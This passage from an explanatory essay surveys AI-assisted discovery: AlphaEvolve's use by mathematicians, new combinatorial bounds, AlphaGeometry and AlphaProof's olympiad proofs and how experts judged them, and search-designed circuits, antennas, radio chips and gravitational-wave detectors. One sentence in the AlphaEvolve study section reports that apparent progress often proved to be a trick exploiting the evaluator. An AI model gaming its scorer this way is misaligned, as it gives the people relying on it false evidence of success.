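Other mathematicians have since used AlphaEvolve on their own problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 of them through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. "Intentmaking" means using experiments to work out what to ask for, and "sensemaking" means interpreting the results.

One participant wanted to slice every edge of an object with as few flat cuts as possible. AlphaEvolve quickly found an easy solution and then made no progress, because the score did not measure how close a new attempt was to using one fewer cut. The participant suggested giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team then proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but would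 still favour complete ones.

The finished programs often ran to more than 1,000 lines. The mathematicians usually judged progress from graphs of the scores, the objects the programs produced and pictures of those objects, rather than by reading the code. Short language-model summaries helped them decide which programs to examine more closely. Some let an experiment continue after it found a good solution, in case a simpler one appeared. One participant couldn't tell whether a solution was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Apparent progress often turned out to be a trick that exploited the evaluator.

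The study is better evidence of how people work with AlphaEvolve than of how well the approach works. Google DeepMind staff ran the study on their own system, and the participants did not have to pay for computing or keep within strict limits.

Two papers by the mathematician Bérczi came out of the study. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as an experimental engine that optimizes whatever the evaluation code measures. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), he writes that the mathematician must still design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, treat the resulting constructions as conjectures or proof sketches, and supply the arguments that turn them into theorems.

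### New results in 2026

Many of the newer results improve a bound by constructing a single object. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n such that every graph with n vertices contains either r vertices that are all joined to each other or s vertices with no edges between them. A graph with n vertices that contains neither shows that R(r, s) is greater than n. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve nine of these lower bounds. Five rose by one, and the largest gain was for R(4, 19), from 213 to 219.

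AlphaEvolve wrote a separate search program for each case, and a program that worked for one case did not seem to work for others. Nagda and colleagues compared some of these programs with ones designed by people. For R(4, 13), AlphaEvolve's program started from the same kind of algebraic graph as the human program behind the previous record, but improved the graph differently. Many of the evolved programs also combined several search methods where a human program would use one. The researchers know of no search in the literature similar to the R(4, 10) program, which only matched the existing record.

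For two of the smallest cases, R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), AlphaEvolve's programs simply contained the known graphs, which the language model had memorized. A system that matches a published record may therefore be reproducing a memorized answer.

Similar work no longer requires access to Google's system. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used an open-source program called OpenEvolve with models from Google and Anthropic. They wanted to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in 1s. For three grid sizes, they reached a known upper limit, which settled the exact answer. The maximum for an 11 × 21 grid, for example, is 116. They also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes, for no more than about $30 per size. They know of no earlier lower bounds for these sizes,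 so the new ones are hard to assess. When the method was run on seven sizes with known answers, it found the answer for four.

AlphaEvolve also helped lower the bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.371177, the last improvement before OpenAI's proof of 9/4. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) obtained this bound by choosing millions of numbers to make it as low as possible. They first designed a better method for choosing the numbers, which accounts for about 60% of the improvement over the previous bound. AlphaEvolve then refined their program, which produced the rest of the improvement.

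One surprising result came from a program that people could read. Five mathematicians were studying permutations, the ways to order a deck of numbered cards. Swapping cards leads from one order to another, and a "Bruhat interval" contains every order that lies between two given ones. With three cards, the interval from 213 to 321 also contains 231 and 312, and these four orders form the corners of a square. Larger intervals are usually much more complicated. The mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search overnight for intervals with a large "d-invariant", which roughly measures how complex an interval is.

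It produced a program of about 50 lines. According to Quanta Magazine, Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The group analysed this short version and found that its intervals are hypercubes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of squares and cubes. They published the result in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky, Plaza and colleagues, 2026).

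Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for hypercubes. Geordie Williamson, one of the five, told Quanta that the structure had gone unnoticed for 50 years. Nicolás Libedinsky, another of the five, said that a human who had produced AlphaEvolve's output would be "an extremely creative human". The hypercube structure is therefore a better candidate for an unhuman idea than the Kakeya sets, although AlphaEvolve was only maximizing a number and people recognized what it had found. In October, *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) helped explain the structure. It gave a second proof that the intervals are hypercubes and showed that the associated geometric spaces are built up in layers from projective lines, which are among the simplest spaces in geometry.

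## Mathematicians' judgments of AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof search for proofs, while its AlphaEvolve usually finds an object and leaves the proof to someone else. Readers expect a proof to show both that a statement is true and why. A computer can check that the statement is true, barring a fault in the checking program, so mathematicians have argued mostly about how well these proofs explain why and how good their ideas are.

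Both systems have mainly tackled problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students write proofs for six problems over two days.

### Adding points to a diagram

Many geometry problems become routine once someone draws the right extra point. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD. Their sides match in length, so their angles match too, including those at B and C.

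AlphaGeometry uses a symbolic engine for the routine steps of a proof and a language model to add points, lines or circles to the diagram. The engine applies fixed geometric rules until it reaches the goal or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, the language model adds one of these objects and the engine tries again (Trinh and Luong, 2024, *AlphaGeometry*).

The language model learned without human proofs. The researchers generated a billion random diagrams and ran the engine on each to find everything it could prove. They traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram that its proof used. When a proof needed a point that the fact did not mention, the model got an example of a useful addition to a diagram. Filtering left 100 million examples, nine million of them with additions. The finished system solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, close to the gold medallists' average of 25.9.

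*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger version. Its engine is over 300 times faster, and the system runs several searches at once that share the facts they prove. It solved 42 of 50 problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, compared with an average of 40.9 for gold medallists. The engine solved 16 of these without added points. Of 26 problems that need added points, the system solved only two when it used the language model's first choice each time, and nine when it sampled 32 suggestions. The other successes depended on searching through combinations of suggestions.

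### Proof as a game against Lean

AlphaProof works on other kinds of problem and writes its proofs in Lean. A Lean user builds a proof from "tactics", small programs that each transform what remains to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) treats building a proof as a game. The position is the list of known facts and remaining goals. Each move is a tactic and lowers the score by one point. The game ends when no goals remain.

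Like AlphaTensor, AlphaProof combines a neural network with tree search. The network first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people. It then learned from its own proofs through reinforcement learning. A language model produced the practice problems by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, since AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving the resulting statements.

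For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further on variants of the problem itself. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of these, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practises on them until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues took the idea from the mathematician George Pólya, who advised people stuck on a problem to try a related one first. No person could follow this advice on such a scale, so AlphaProof reaches these proofs by an unhuman route.

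### The 2024 olympiad

At the 2024 olympiad, the two systems together solved four of the six problems. The table compares this with the contestants' results, as summarized in a blog post, *AlphaProof and the IMO*.

| Problem | Subject | Contestants with full marks | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Most | AlphaProof, 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | About a third | AlphaProof, 2–3 days |
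| 3 | Combinatorics | Almost none | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | Most | AlphaGeometry 2, 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | About a third | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | Five people | AlphaProof, 2–3 days |

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the proofs. They gave all four full marks, a total of 28 points out of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that this was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

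The systems and the human contestants worked under different conditions. Contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three problems, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that they would also have solved far more if given three days. Experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand.

AlphaProof's three problems each required an answer as well as a proof. A language model generated 500 candidate answers to each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

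Both failures were in combinatorics, AlphaProof's weakest subject. With the most computing time, it solved 76% of past olympiad problems in number theory, 73% in algebra and 20% in combinatorics. In Problem 5, a snail must cross a grid of hidden monsters, and the solver has to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. People find it natural to think about strategies like this, but the experts needed more than a day to express the problem in Lean.

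### Clean geometry and ugly Lean

Google DeepMind asked Evan Chen, an olympiad coach and former gold medallist, to evaluate some of the solutions produced by the first version of AlphaGeometry. He called its output impressive because it is "both verifiable and clean". AlphaGeometry uses angles and similar triangles, as students do. Chen said one could instead have imagined a program that turned every problem into coordinates and produced pages of tedious algebra. AlphaGeometry's proofs can still be long, and one for a 2015 problem has 109 steps.

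Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works with Lean, found it amazing that AlphaProof had solved three problems, including the hardest, but he found the formal proofs "incredibly ugly". He said so in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion that Wieser (2024) opened in the Lean community's chat on the day of the announcement. He had no idea what the code was doing in some individual steps. In one place, AlphaProof had surrounded u(−a) with brackets, arrows and other symbols that had no effect. Another Lean user noticed notation that he hadn't known was allowed.

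Hubert and colleagues later published more proofs in the same style. Several use "and" as a variable name. One, for an integral from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, splits into two cases depending on whether any real numbers exist, then rules out the case where none exist in a single step.

AlphaProof writes proofs that confuse experts even though it first trained on human code and mathematics, while AlphaGeometry, which learned from random diagrams, writes proofs that a student can follow. The difference probably comes from how each system represents proofs. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine can use only the rules that people gave it, and Chervonyi and colleagues write that the team preferred classical geometry as more humanlike than algebra. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which accepts many strange ways of writing the same step.

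During the main stage of reinforcement learning, 90% of the steps AlphaProof trained on came from its own proofs and disproofs, and only 10% from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Kim Morrison, a mathematician and Lean developer, took the odd syntax as a sign that AlphaProof was closer to a game player practising against Lean than to a language model reading human proofs.

But Lean proofs do not have to be ugly. Joseph Myers wrote Lean proofs of the same three problems, based on human solutions, in the style that Mathlib's reviewers expect.

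The published versions of AlphaProof's olympiad proofs are also easier to follow than its raw output, because they contain English comments that explain the steps. Wieser, who worked on the system, confirmed that Lean experts had added the comments to help the public understand the proofs. One of these experts said that the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise".

### Induction on the number 12

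The oddest step van Doorn found comes at the start of the proof for Problem 2. Before introducing any variables, AlphaProof begins an induction on the number 12, which it writes as 10 + 2.

Induction proves a statement about every whole number by proving it for 0, then showing that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. But Problem 2 has nothing to do with the number 12, so the statement is the same in every case. The case for 0 is the whole problem, and AlphaProof solves it there. The second step assumes the statement and asks for a proof of it, so AlphaProof only has to point out that the two match.

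The proof is valid because both parts of the induction are valid. Lean checks that each step follows from what came before, but not whether the step is useful. Van Doorn thought a student who wrote the same proof would probably get full marks, because olympiad graders forgive useless material if the correct argument is also there.

Another participant asked whether AlphaProof should have been rewarded for shorter proofs. The 2025 paper shows that it was, since every tactic lowers the score by a point, but this does little to discourage a detour like the induction. When a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts toward the score. The induction therefore lowers the score by one point, and the trivial second part doesn't lower it further. AlphaProof also stops as soon as it has a complete proof and doesn't go back to tidy it.

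Counting tactics also says little about how easy a proof is to read, because a single tactic can do a great deal. One of the published proofs concerns four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1. The task is to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1. AlphaProof needs only two steps:

1. It quotes a standard inequality between two kinds of average, which shows that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d².
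2. It calls a tactic that proves inequalities automatically, and suggests that it use the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

A person could easily have thought of the first step. The second step finishes the proof, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about why those cubes help.

Kevin Lacker, another participant in the discussion, compared the useless steps to the pointless moves AlphaGo played once it was winning. Myers suggested that the useless steps might give the system more time to "think", since language models sometimes do better when they write extra words before an answer. According to the 2025 paper, AlphaProof's network receives only the current state of the proof, so it can't use the text of earlier steps. This makes Myers's suggestion less likely, at least for whole steps.

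### An extra point in Problem 4

Code can be ugly even when the idea in it is good. The 2024 geometry problem is a good example for examining an idea by itself, because AlphaGeometry 2's main contribution was adding one extra point to the diagram.

In the problem, I is the centre of the circle that touches all three sides of a triangle ABC. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and L is the midpoint of AB. The solver has to prove that an angle at I involving L and an angle at P add up to 180°. This is difficult because L and P seem to have little to do with each other.

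AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI so that the angle AEB is 90°. This makes AB the longest side of a right-angled triangle, so the midpoint L of AB is equally far from all three corners. Triangle ALE therefore has LA = LE, and the angle between these sides equals the original triangle's angle at B.

Triangle IPC also has two equal sides, PI and PC, and the angle between them equals the angle at B. The two triangles are therefore similar, which connects L to P. Google DeepMind says that E "helps give purpose to the midpoint" and creates many pairs of similar triangles like this one.

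A person may not have thought of E quickly, but its purpose is easy to see afterwards, and dropping a perpendicular is one of the most familiar steps in geometry. By the standards of the earlier sections, E is more like AlphaDev's swap move than a new kind of mathematics.

Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts and olympiad medallists see "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry's solutions. The system's developers chose the people who gave this opinion, which concerns a selection of solutions.

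Others have been less surprised that a machine can find such points. Ngô Bảo Châu, another Fields Medal winner, called the first AlphaGeometry's results stunning, but also compared olympiad geometry to chess because both have rather few sensible moves at each step. *AlphaProof and the IMO* similarly says that the diagrams contain only points, lines, angles and circles with standard relationships. Researchers have since matched AlphaGeometry by adding points at random.

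### Ideas in Problems 2 and 6

AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 has a strange opening but contains an ordinary and rather elegant argument. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. The only answer is a = b = 1.

The trick is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1:

- A theorem of Euler's guarantees that there are large values of n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1.
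- For the exponent just before such an n, aⁿ⁻¹ leaves the same remainder as −b, because multiplying either by a gives remainder 1. So aⁿ⁻¹ + b is a multiple of ab + 1, and so is bⁿ⁻¹ + a.
- The common divisor is therefore a multiple of ab + 1. Since it no longer changes, this must also be true for n itself.
- But aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, and bⁿ + a the same as 1 + a. So ab + 1 divides both a + 1 and b + 1, which is possible only if a and b are both 1.

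According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, AlphaProof's argument more or less matches the nicest of the official solutions. The only mathematical oddity is that AlphaProof works out what would follow if ab + 1 divided the common divisor before proving that it does.

The blog post also tests how hard the trick is to find. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a general language model from 2025, failed to solve the problem in about a dozen attempts. When told to consider remainders modulo ab + 1 and use Euler's theorem, it wrote a valid proof. Finding the trick was therefore most of the difficulty, and AlphaProof deserves credit for finding it. But the idea was not unhuman, since the official solution already used it.

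Problem 6 produced the sharpest disagreement. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions) that satisfy at least one of two equations for every x and y:

- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The problem is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function, which is two. A full solution has to prove that no function gives more than two values and provide a function that gives exactly two. One such function rounds x down to a whole number and subtracts the part that was removed. The sum is 0 for r = 0 and −½ − 1½ = −2 for r = ½.

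Google DeepMind quotes Gowers as saying that the program's ability to find "a non-obvious construction like this" was very impressive and well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) says that AlphaProof's solution to its hardest problem "wasn't very insightful".

*AlphaProof and the IMO*, which seems to be by the same writer as the Epoch article, gives the reasons for this verdict. A person would first prove general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice and takes every rational value. These facts build on one another and gradually show what kind of function f must be. AlphaProof doesn't seem to prove anything general about f. Instead, it works through every case in a very long list. The post calls this "a complete grind" and says it looks unlike any human solution the writer had seen.

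The two opinions may be about different parts of the solution. Google DeepMind doesn't say which construction Gowers meant, but he may have meant the function with two values, since ruling out a third value takes an argument rather than a construction. AlphaProof could have found the function cleverly and then ruled out a third value by grinding through cases. If the description of the cases is right, the second part is unhuman mainly because it lacks an explanation. A reader can confirm every case without learning what kind of function the problem describes.

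*AlphaProof and the IMO* also argues that the two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were the ones that needed more creativity. This is reasonable, but four problems of medium or high difficulty are very few to judge from. The two unsolved problems were also in combinatorics, which is harder to express in Lean, and that could explain the failures equally well.

### Would mathematicians and machines understand each other?

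Morrison was excited that AlphaProof worked, but a little worried about whether future AI and human mathematicians would be "mutually comprehensible". The 2024 proofs give two reasons for this worry, only one of which looks easy to fix.

The style of the code can be improved without changing the argument. Jason Rute, who studies AI for theorem proving, thought language models could do this with existing technology, since rewriting a correct proof is much easier than finding one. David Renshaw, a Lean user, soon made a video that walks through a heavily cleaned-up version of the proof for Problem 2. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports less success in getting language models of early 2025 to tidy the code.

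Improving the mathematics may be much harder than improving the formatting. Jason Gross, another participant in the discussion, said that turning a brute-force proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for all numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ into something like the real proof would be about as hard as proving the theorem from scratch. Similarly, better formatting would make the cases in Problem 6 easier to read, but it would not add the general facts about f that a human solution contains.

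Morrison also thought a system could be useful even if nobody understood its proofs. Mathematicians working on a large problem often come across a smaller statement that would help if it were true. If a machine answered only "yes", they would know that the approach was worth pursuing. Buzzard was more doubtful about research in his own field, number theory. Olympiad problems need only a small, well-known set of techniques, whereas many of the questions he cared about could not yet even be stated in Lean.

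Hubert and colleagues accept a version of this limit. They say that AlphaProof has succeeded mainly on competition problems, which use a fixed library of concepts, and that research also requires inventing new ones. AlphaProof contributed to research on Kakeya sets, but only by formalizing an existing argument.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A year after AlphaProof's result, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Epoch AI found that most of these proofs took the same approach as human solutions.

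Epoch AI rates Problem 3 as the hardest of the five and found the logic of OpenAI's proof "perfectly human-like". Only the wording was strange, with clipped sentences that read like private notes and often left out words. AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 was almost the reverse, since people could add clear comments to it but the argument remained unlike a human one.

Problem 1 was an exception, although it was the easiest for people. It involves using n lines to cover a triangular array with n dots along each side. The edge of the array has 3n − 3 dots, and a line that doesn't run along a side can cover at most two of them. When n is 4 or more, n such lines can't cover the whole edge, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its dots leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle and n − 1 lines. Repeating this reduces every case to n = 3.

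Chen's solution covers the reduction in a single sentence, because a reader can picture the smaller triangle. The language models used the same idea but expressed it in an unusual form, as paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that they lacked the spatial intuition to see the reduction and had to prove it another way.

Proofs in ordinary language have a different weakness from AlphaProof's, which is that a clear style can hide a mistake. No computer was checking the steps, so Epoch AI was impressed that the models had produced five proofs without a logical gap. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician who works on infinite-dimensional categories says chatbots give her clearly written arguments that tend to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier of research. Every model she asked made the same false assumption about her field. She writes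 that she will never trust a language model's proof that she can't verify herself.

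## Searching for physical designs

A computer can check a matrix multiplication scheme or a Lean proof completely, but an antenna or a radio chip also has to work once someone builds it. Engineers have used automatic search to design such hardware since the 1990s. The main searches below use random changes or step-by-step numerical improvement, with no language model, so if the results look familiar, training on human writing can't be the reason.

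### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that tells apart two square-wave tones, one at 1 kHz and the other at 10 kHz. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by loading new settings. His search used a 10 × 10 corner of cells, which takes 1,800 bits to configure.

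The task would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, and even the faster wave takes about 20,000 times as long to repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search began with 50 random bit strings. The evaluator loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and compared the average output voltages for the two frequencies. The program made each new generation mainly by combining higher-scoring strings and flipping a few bits. Running 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

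Thompson had to design the reward carefully. Earlier experiments failed because the evaluator registered only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, so it did not reward small improvements. At first, circuits that copied the input to the output scored slightly above zero and the search got stuck on them, so he recalibrated the reward so that they scored zero.

The best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope after about 4,100 generations. Thompson writes that some earlier outputs would have seemed "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Digital designers treat every signal as a 0 or a 1, but the transistors in a logic gate can also produce voltages in between. The reward didn't penalize circuits for using those voltages.

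To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze the outputs of as many as he could without harming performance. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no chain of connections to the circuit's output, yet freezing them made the circuit work less well. Freezing one of them disrupted the circuit severely, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

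The circuit also depended on its position on the chip and on the temperature. When Thompson loaded it onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations produced a perfect circuit. The original circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when he heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. He suspected that it would fail on another chip of the same model, but did not test this in the experiment. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures.

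This circuit has a stronger claim to be unhuman than most of the results in earlier sections, because its idea is unlike a human designer's and it lacks an explanation. According to Thompson, a person would not design it because predicting its behaviour would mean solving equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon. Engineers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other, but his search did not need those restrictions.

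### An antenna in orbit

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites in March 2006 with antennas designed by an evolutionary search. Linden, Hornby and colleagues represented each candidate as instructions for adding a length of wire or turning in a new direction. A simulator calculated how strongly the antenna would transmit and receive in the required directions and how much power it would reflect instead of radiating, and the reward combined these measures.

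The first successful design had four identical arms. NASA then chose a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to work straight along its axis, where the symmetry of the four arms cancelled the signal. The researchers restricted the search to designs with a single unbranched arm and had a new prototype within a month. Tests in an echo-free chamber confirmed that it met the mission's requirements.

A contractor had already designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. Each satellite carries two antennas. On a model of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. Linden and colleagues describe the evolved antenna's shape as unusual, organic-looking and unlikely to be produced by an expert. The shape is clearly unhuman, but unlike the search that produced Thompson's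 circuit, the search that produced this antenna could use only effects that the simulator modeled.

### Radio chips made of pixels

Radio chips contain metal structures that filter, split and combine signals, or pass them efficiently from one component to the next. Engineers usually start from a standard shape and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, argues that there is no reason to expect these shapes to be close to the best possible. The group uses "inverse design", which starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a structure that produces it.

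*Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas* (Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, 2024) describes a related problem, designing a flat antenna divided into 12 × 12 pixels. If each pixel is either metal or empty, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible patterns. A pattern's score depends on how much of a signal entering each of the antenna's two ports bounces back and how much leaks into the other port.

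Simulating every pattern would take too long, so the researchers ran 300,000 quick simulations and 128,000 accurate ones, and trained a neural network to predict a pattern's simulation results. The network can assess about 4,000 patterns in less than a second. An evolutionary search using these predictions finishes 100 generations in about two minutes.

The neural network therefore helps evaluate designs, whereas in AlphaTensor and AlphaDev a network helps choose the next move. The strange shapes come from the same kind of evolutionary search that Thompson used, and deep learning makes that search fast enough to be practical.

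The group extended the approach to complete circuits in a *Nature Communications* article in December 2024. James (2025) reports in *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design* that the researchers built and tested several structures and circuits, including a broadband amplifier. The search took minutes to design components that used to take weeks.

The group's 2023 amplifier allows a clearer comparison with human designs. It works from 30 to 94 GHz, with an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. According to Liu, Karahan and Sengupta, it covers a wider range than any other reported silicon amplifier for these frequencies that has a peak efficiency above 20%.

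In a passage that appears in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Sengupta writes that the layout of one amplifier looked like "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". He says of such designs in Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025), "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He adds that the system also produces faulty arrangements, which people have to correct.

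Engineers understand the physics and can simulate how any given pattern will behave, but they have no way to divide the pattern into parts and say what each part does. Sengupta says that conventional designers assemble a chip piece by piece, while the AI treats it as a single object. As with Thompson's circuit, the search doesn't need the divisions that make a design understandable to people.

Others have begun to use similar methods. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports a working amplifier with a pixelated component and a measured output of about 25 watts. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes a method from the University of Southern California that flips pixels and simulates each change, without a neural network. If this method also finds designs that conventional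 engineering would miss, as the university says, the freedom to use any pattern of pixels probably matters more than deep learning.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave stretches space slightly in one direction while squeezing it in another. The LIGO observatory detects this by splitting a laser beam, sending the light along two 4 km arms at right angles and comparing the beams when they return. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. *Physical Review X* published the work in 2025.

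Even ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts. To avoid trying them one by one, the researchers started with a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it. The program can therefore change the layout by adjusting numbers, such as the transparency of each mirror, the distances between parts and the power of each laser. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 of these numbers.

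The program calculates which small adjustments would improve the score, makes them and repeats. It ran 1,000 of these searches in parallel, usually starting from the better designs found so far, while another process removed parts that made no difference. The project took about 1.5 million processor-hours. The designs improved little for long periods, then improved sharply when the search found a new strategy.

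The evaluator was a standard simulator called Finesse. It calculated how faint a gravitational wave each design could detect at 100 frequencies. Designs lost points if too much laser power passed through a part or reached the light detectors.

The researchers compared the new designs with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so that a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. More than 50 designs outperformed it. The table shows the largest improvement in sensitivity for each target.

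| Target | Frequencies | Compared with tuned Voyager | Compared with original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of sources | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

These are peak figures, and the average gain can be much smaller. On average, the best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager, and the design for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive. Because the volume of space a detector covers grows with the cube of its range, Krenn and colleagues estimate that the merger design could observe nearly 69 times as many events. All these results come from simulations that leave out some sources of noise.

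The researchers could explain much more than Sengupta's group could. Most of the designs they examined send laser light into the arms from the side, rather than through a beam splitter at the corner. The light from the two arms then meets at the corner and leaves in two directions. The laser light has opposite signs in the two outputs, but the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign in both. A mirror across one output sends its light back so that the laser light cancels and the signals add. The physicist Ronald Drever had proposed a similar arrangement in the early 1980s.

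The supernova design is a better candidate for a new idea. It includes 10-gram mirrors, which are light enough for the laser to push noticeably. Their movement changes the path of the light, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while increasing the noise only slightly. Physicists already knew of this kind of effect, called an optical spring, but Krenn and colleagues describe the new version as a generalization.

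Detectors are probably easier to explain than the radio chips because the searches build them from parts with familiar functions, such as mirrors and beam splitters, and a physicist can ask what happens without one of those parts. The searches for radio chips use pixels of metal, which have no familiar function individually.

### From one design to a general rule

The detector designs were too complicated to read at first. Krenn and colleagues simplified them by setting each mirror to its maximum or minimum transparency and keeping the change if it hardly affected sensitivity. They also replaced groups of mirrors that only shifted the phase of the light with a single mirror, and then tuned the design again. The simplified design for detecting neutron-star mergers is only half as sensitive as the original.

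This procedure explains one detector at a time. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Krenn and colleagues (2024) tried to obtain general rules for quantum experiments directly. These experiments arrange optical parts to put several particles of light into a chosen joint state. An ordinary search finds an arrangement for a particular number of particles and has to start again for each new number.

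The researchers instead trained a language model to write a short Python program that produces the arrangement for every size. The model learned from random programs paired with the states they create, much as AlphaTensor learned from random tensors with known solutions. Some of its programs gave general constructions that were previously unknown. People can read the rule in such a program and apply it to larger experiments, as in AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode.

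### What a simulated score leaves out

A simulated score covers only the conditions tested and the physics in the model. It is therefore weaker evidence than a check of the 4,096 equations for a 4 × 4 matrix multiplication scheme, which cover every pair of matrices the scheme could multiply. When Krenn and colleagues tested fewer than 100 frequencies, their program found designs that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and useless in between.

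A more serious problem was that the main searches ignored thermal noise, the tiny random motion of a mirror's coating. The researchers calculated this noise for their simplified designs and found it unacceptably high in those with short gaps between mirrors. Longer gaps allow wider beams, which reduce the noise, so they raised the minimum gap from 10 cm to 5 m and tuned the designs again. The wide-range design still needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full advantage at low frequencies.

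A simulator also models every part as matching its specification. The detector designs are very sensitive to small errors, although adjusting the lasers afterwards can correct many of these errors. Digital circuits, including those AlphaEvolve has edited for Google's chips, avoid much of this problem because engineers build them to tolerate small variations in voltage.

The radio chip designs rely on a further approximation, because a neural network predicts what the simulator would calculate. But Sengupta's group built and measured its amplifiers, so the evidence for them is much stronger than for the detectors.

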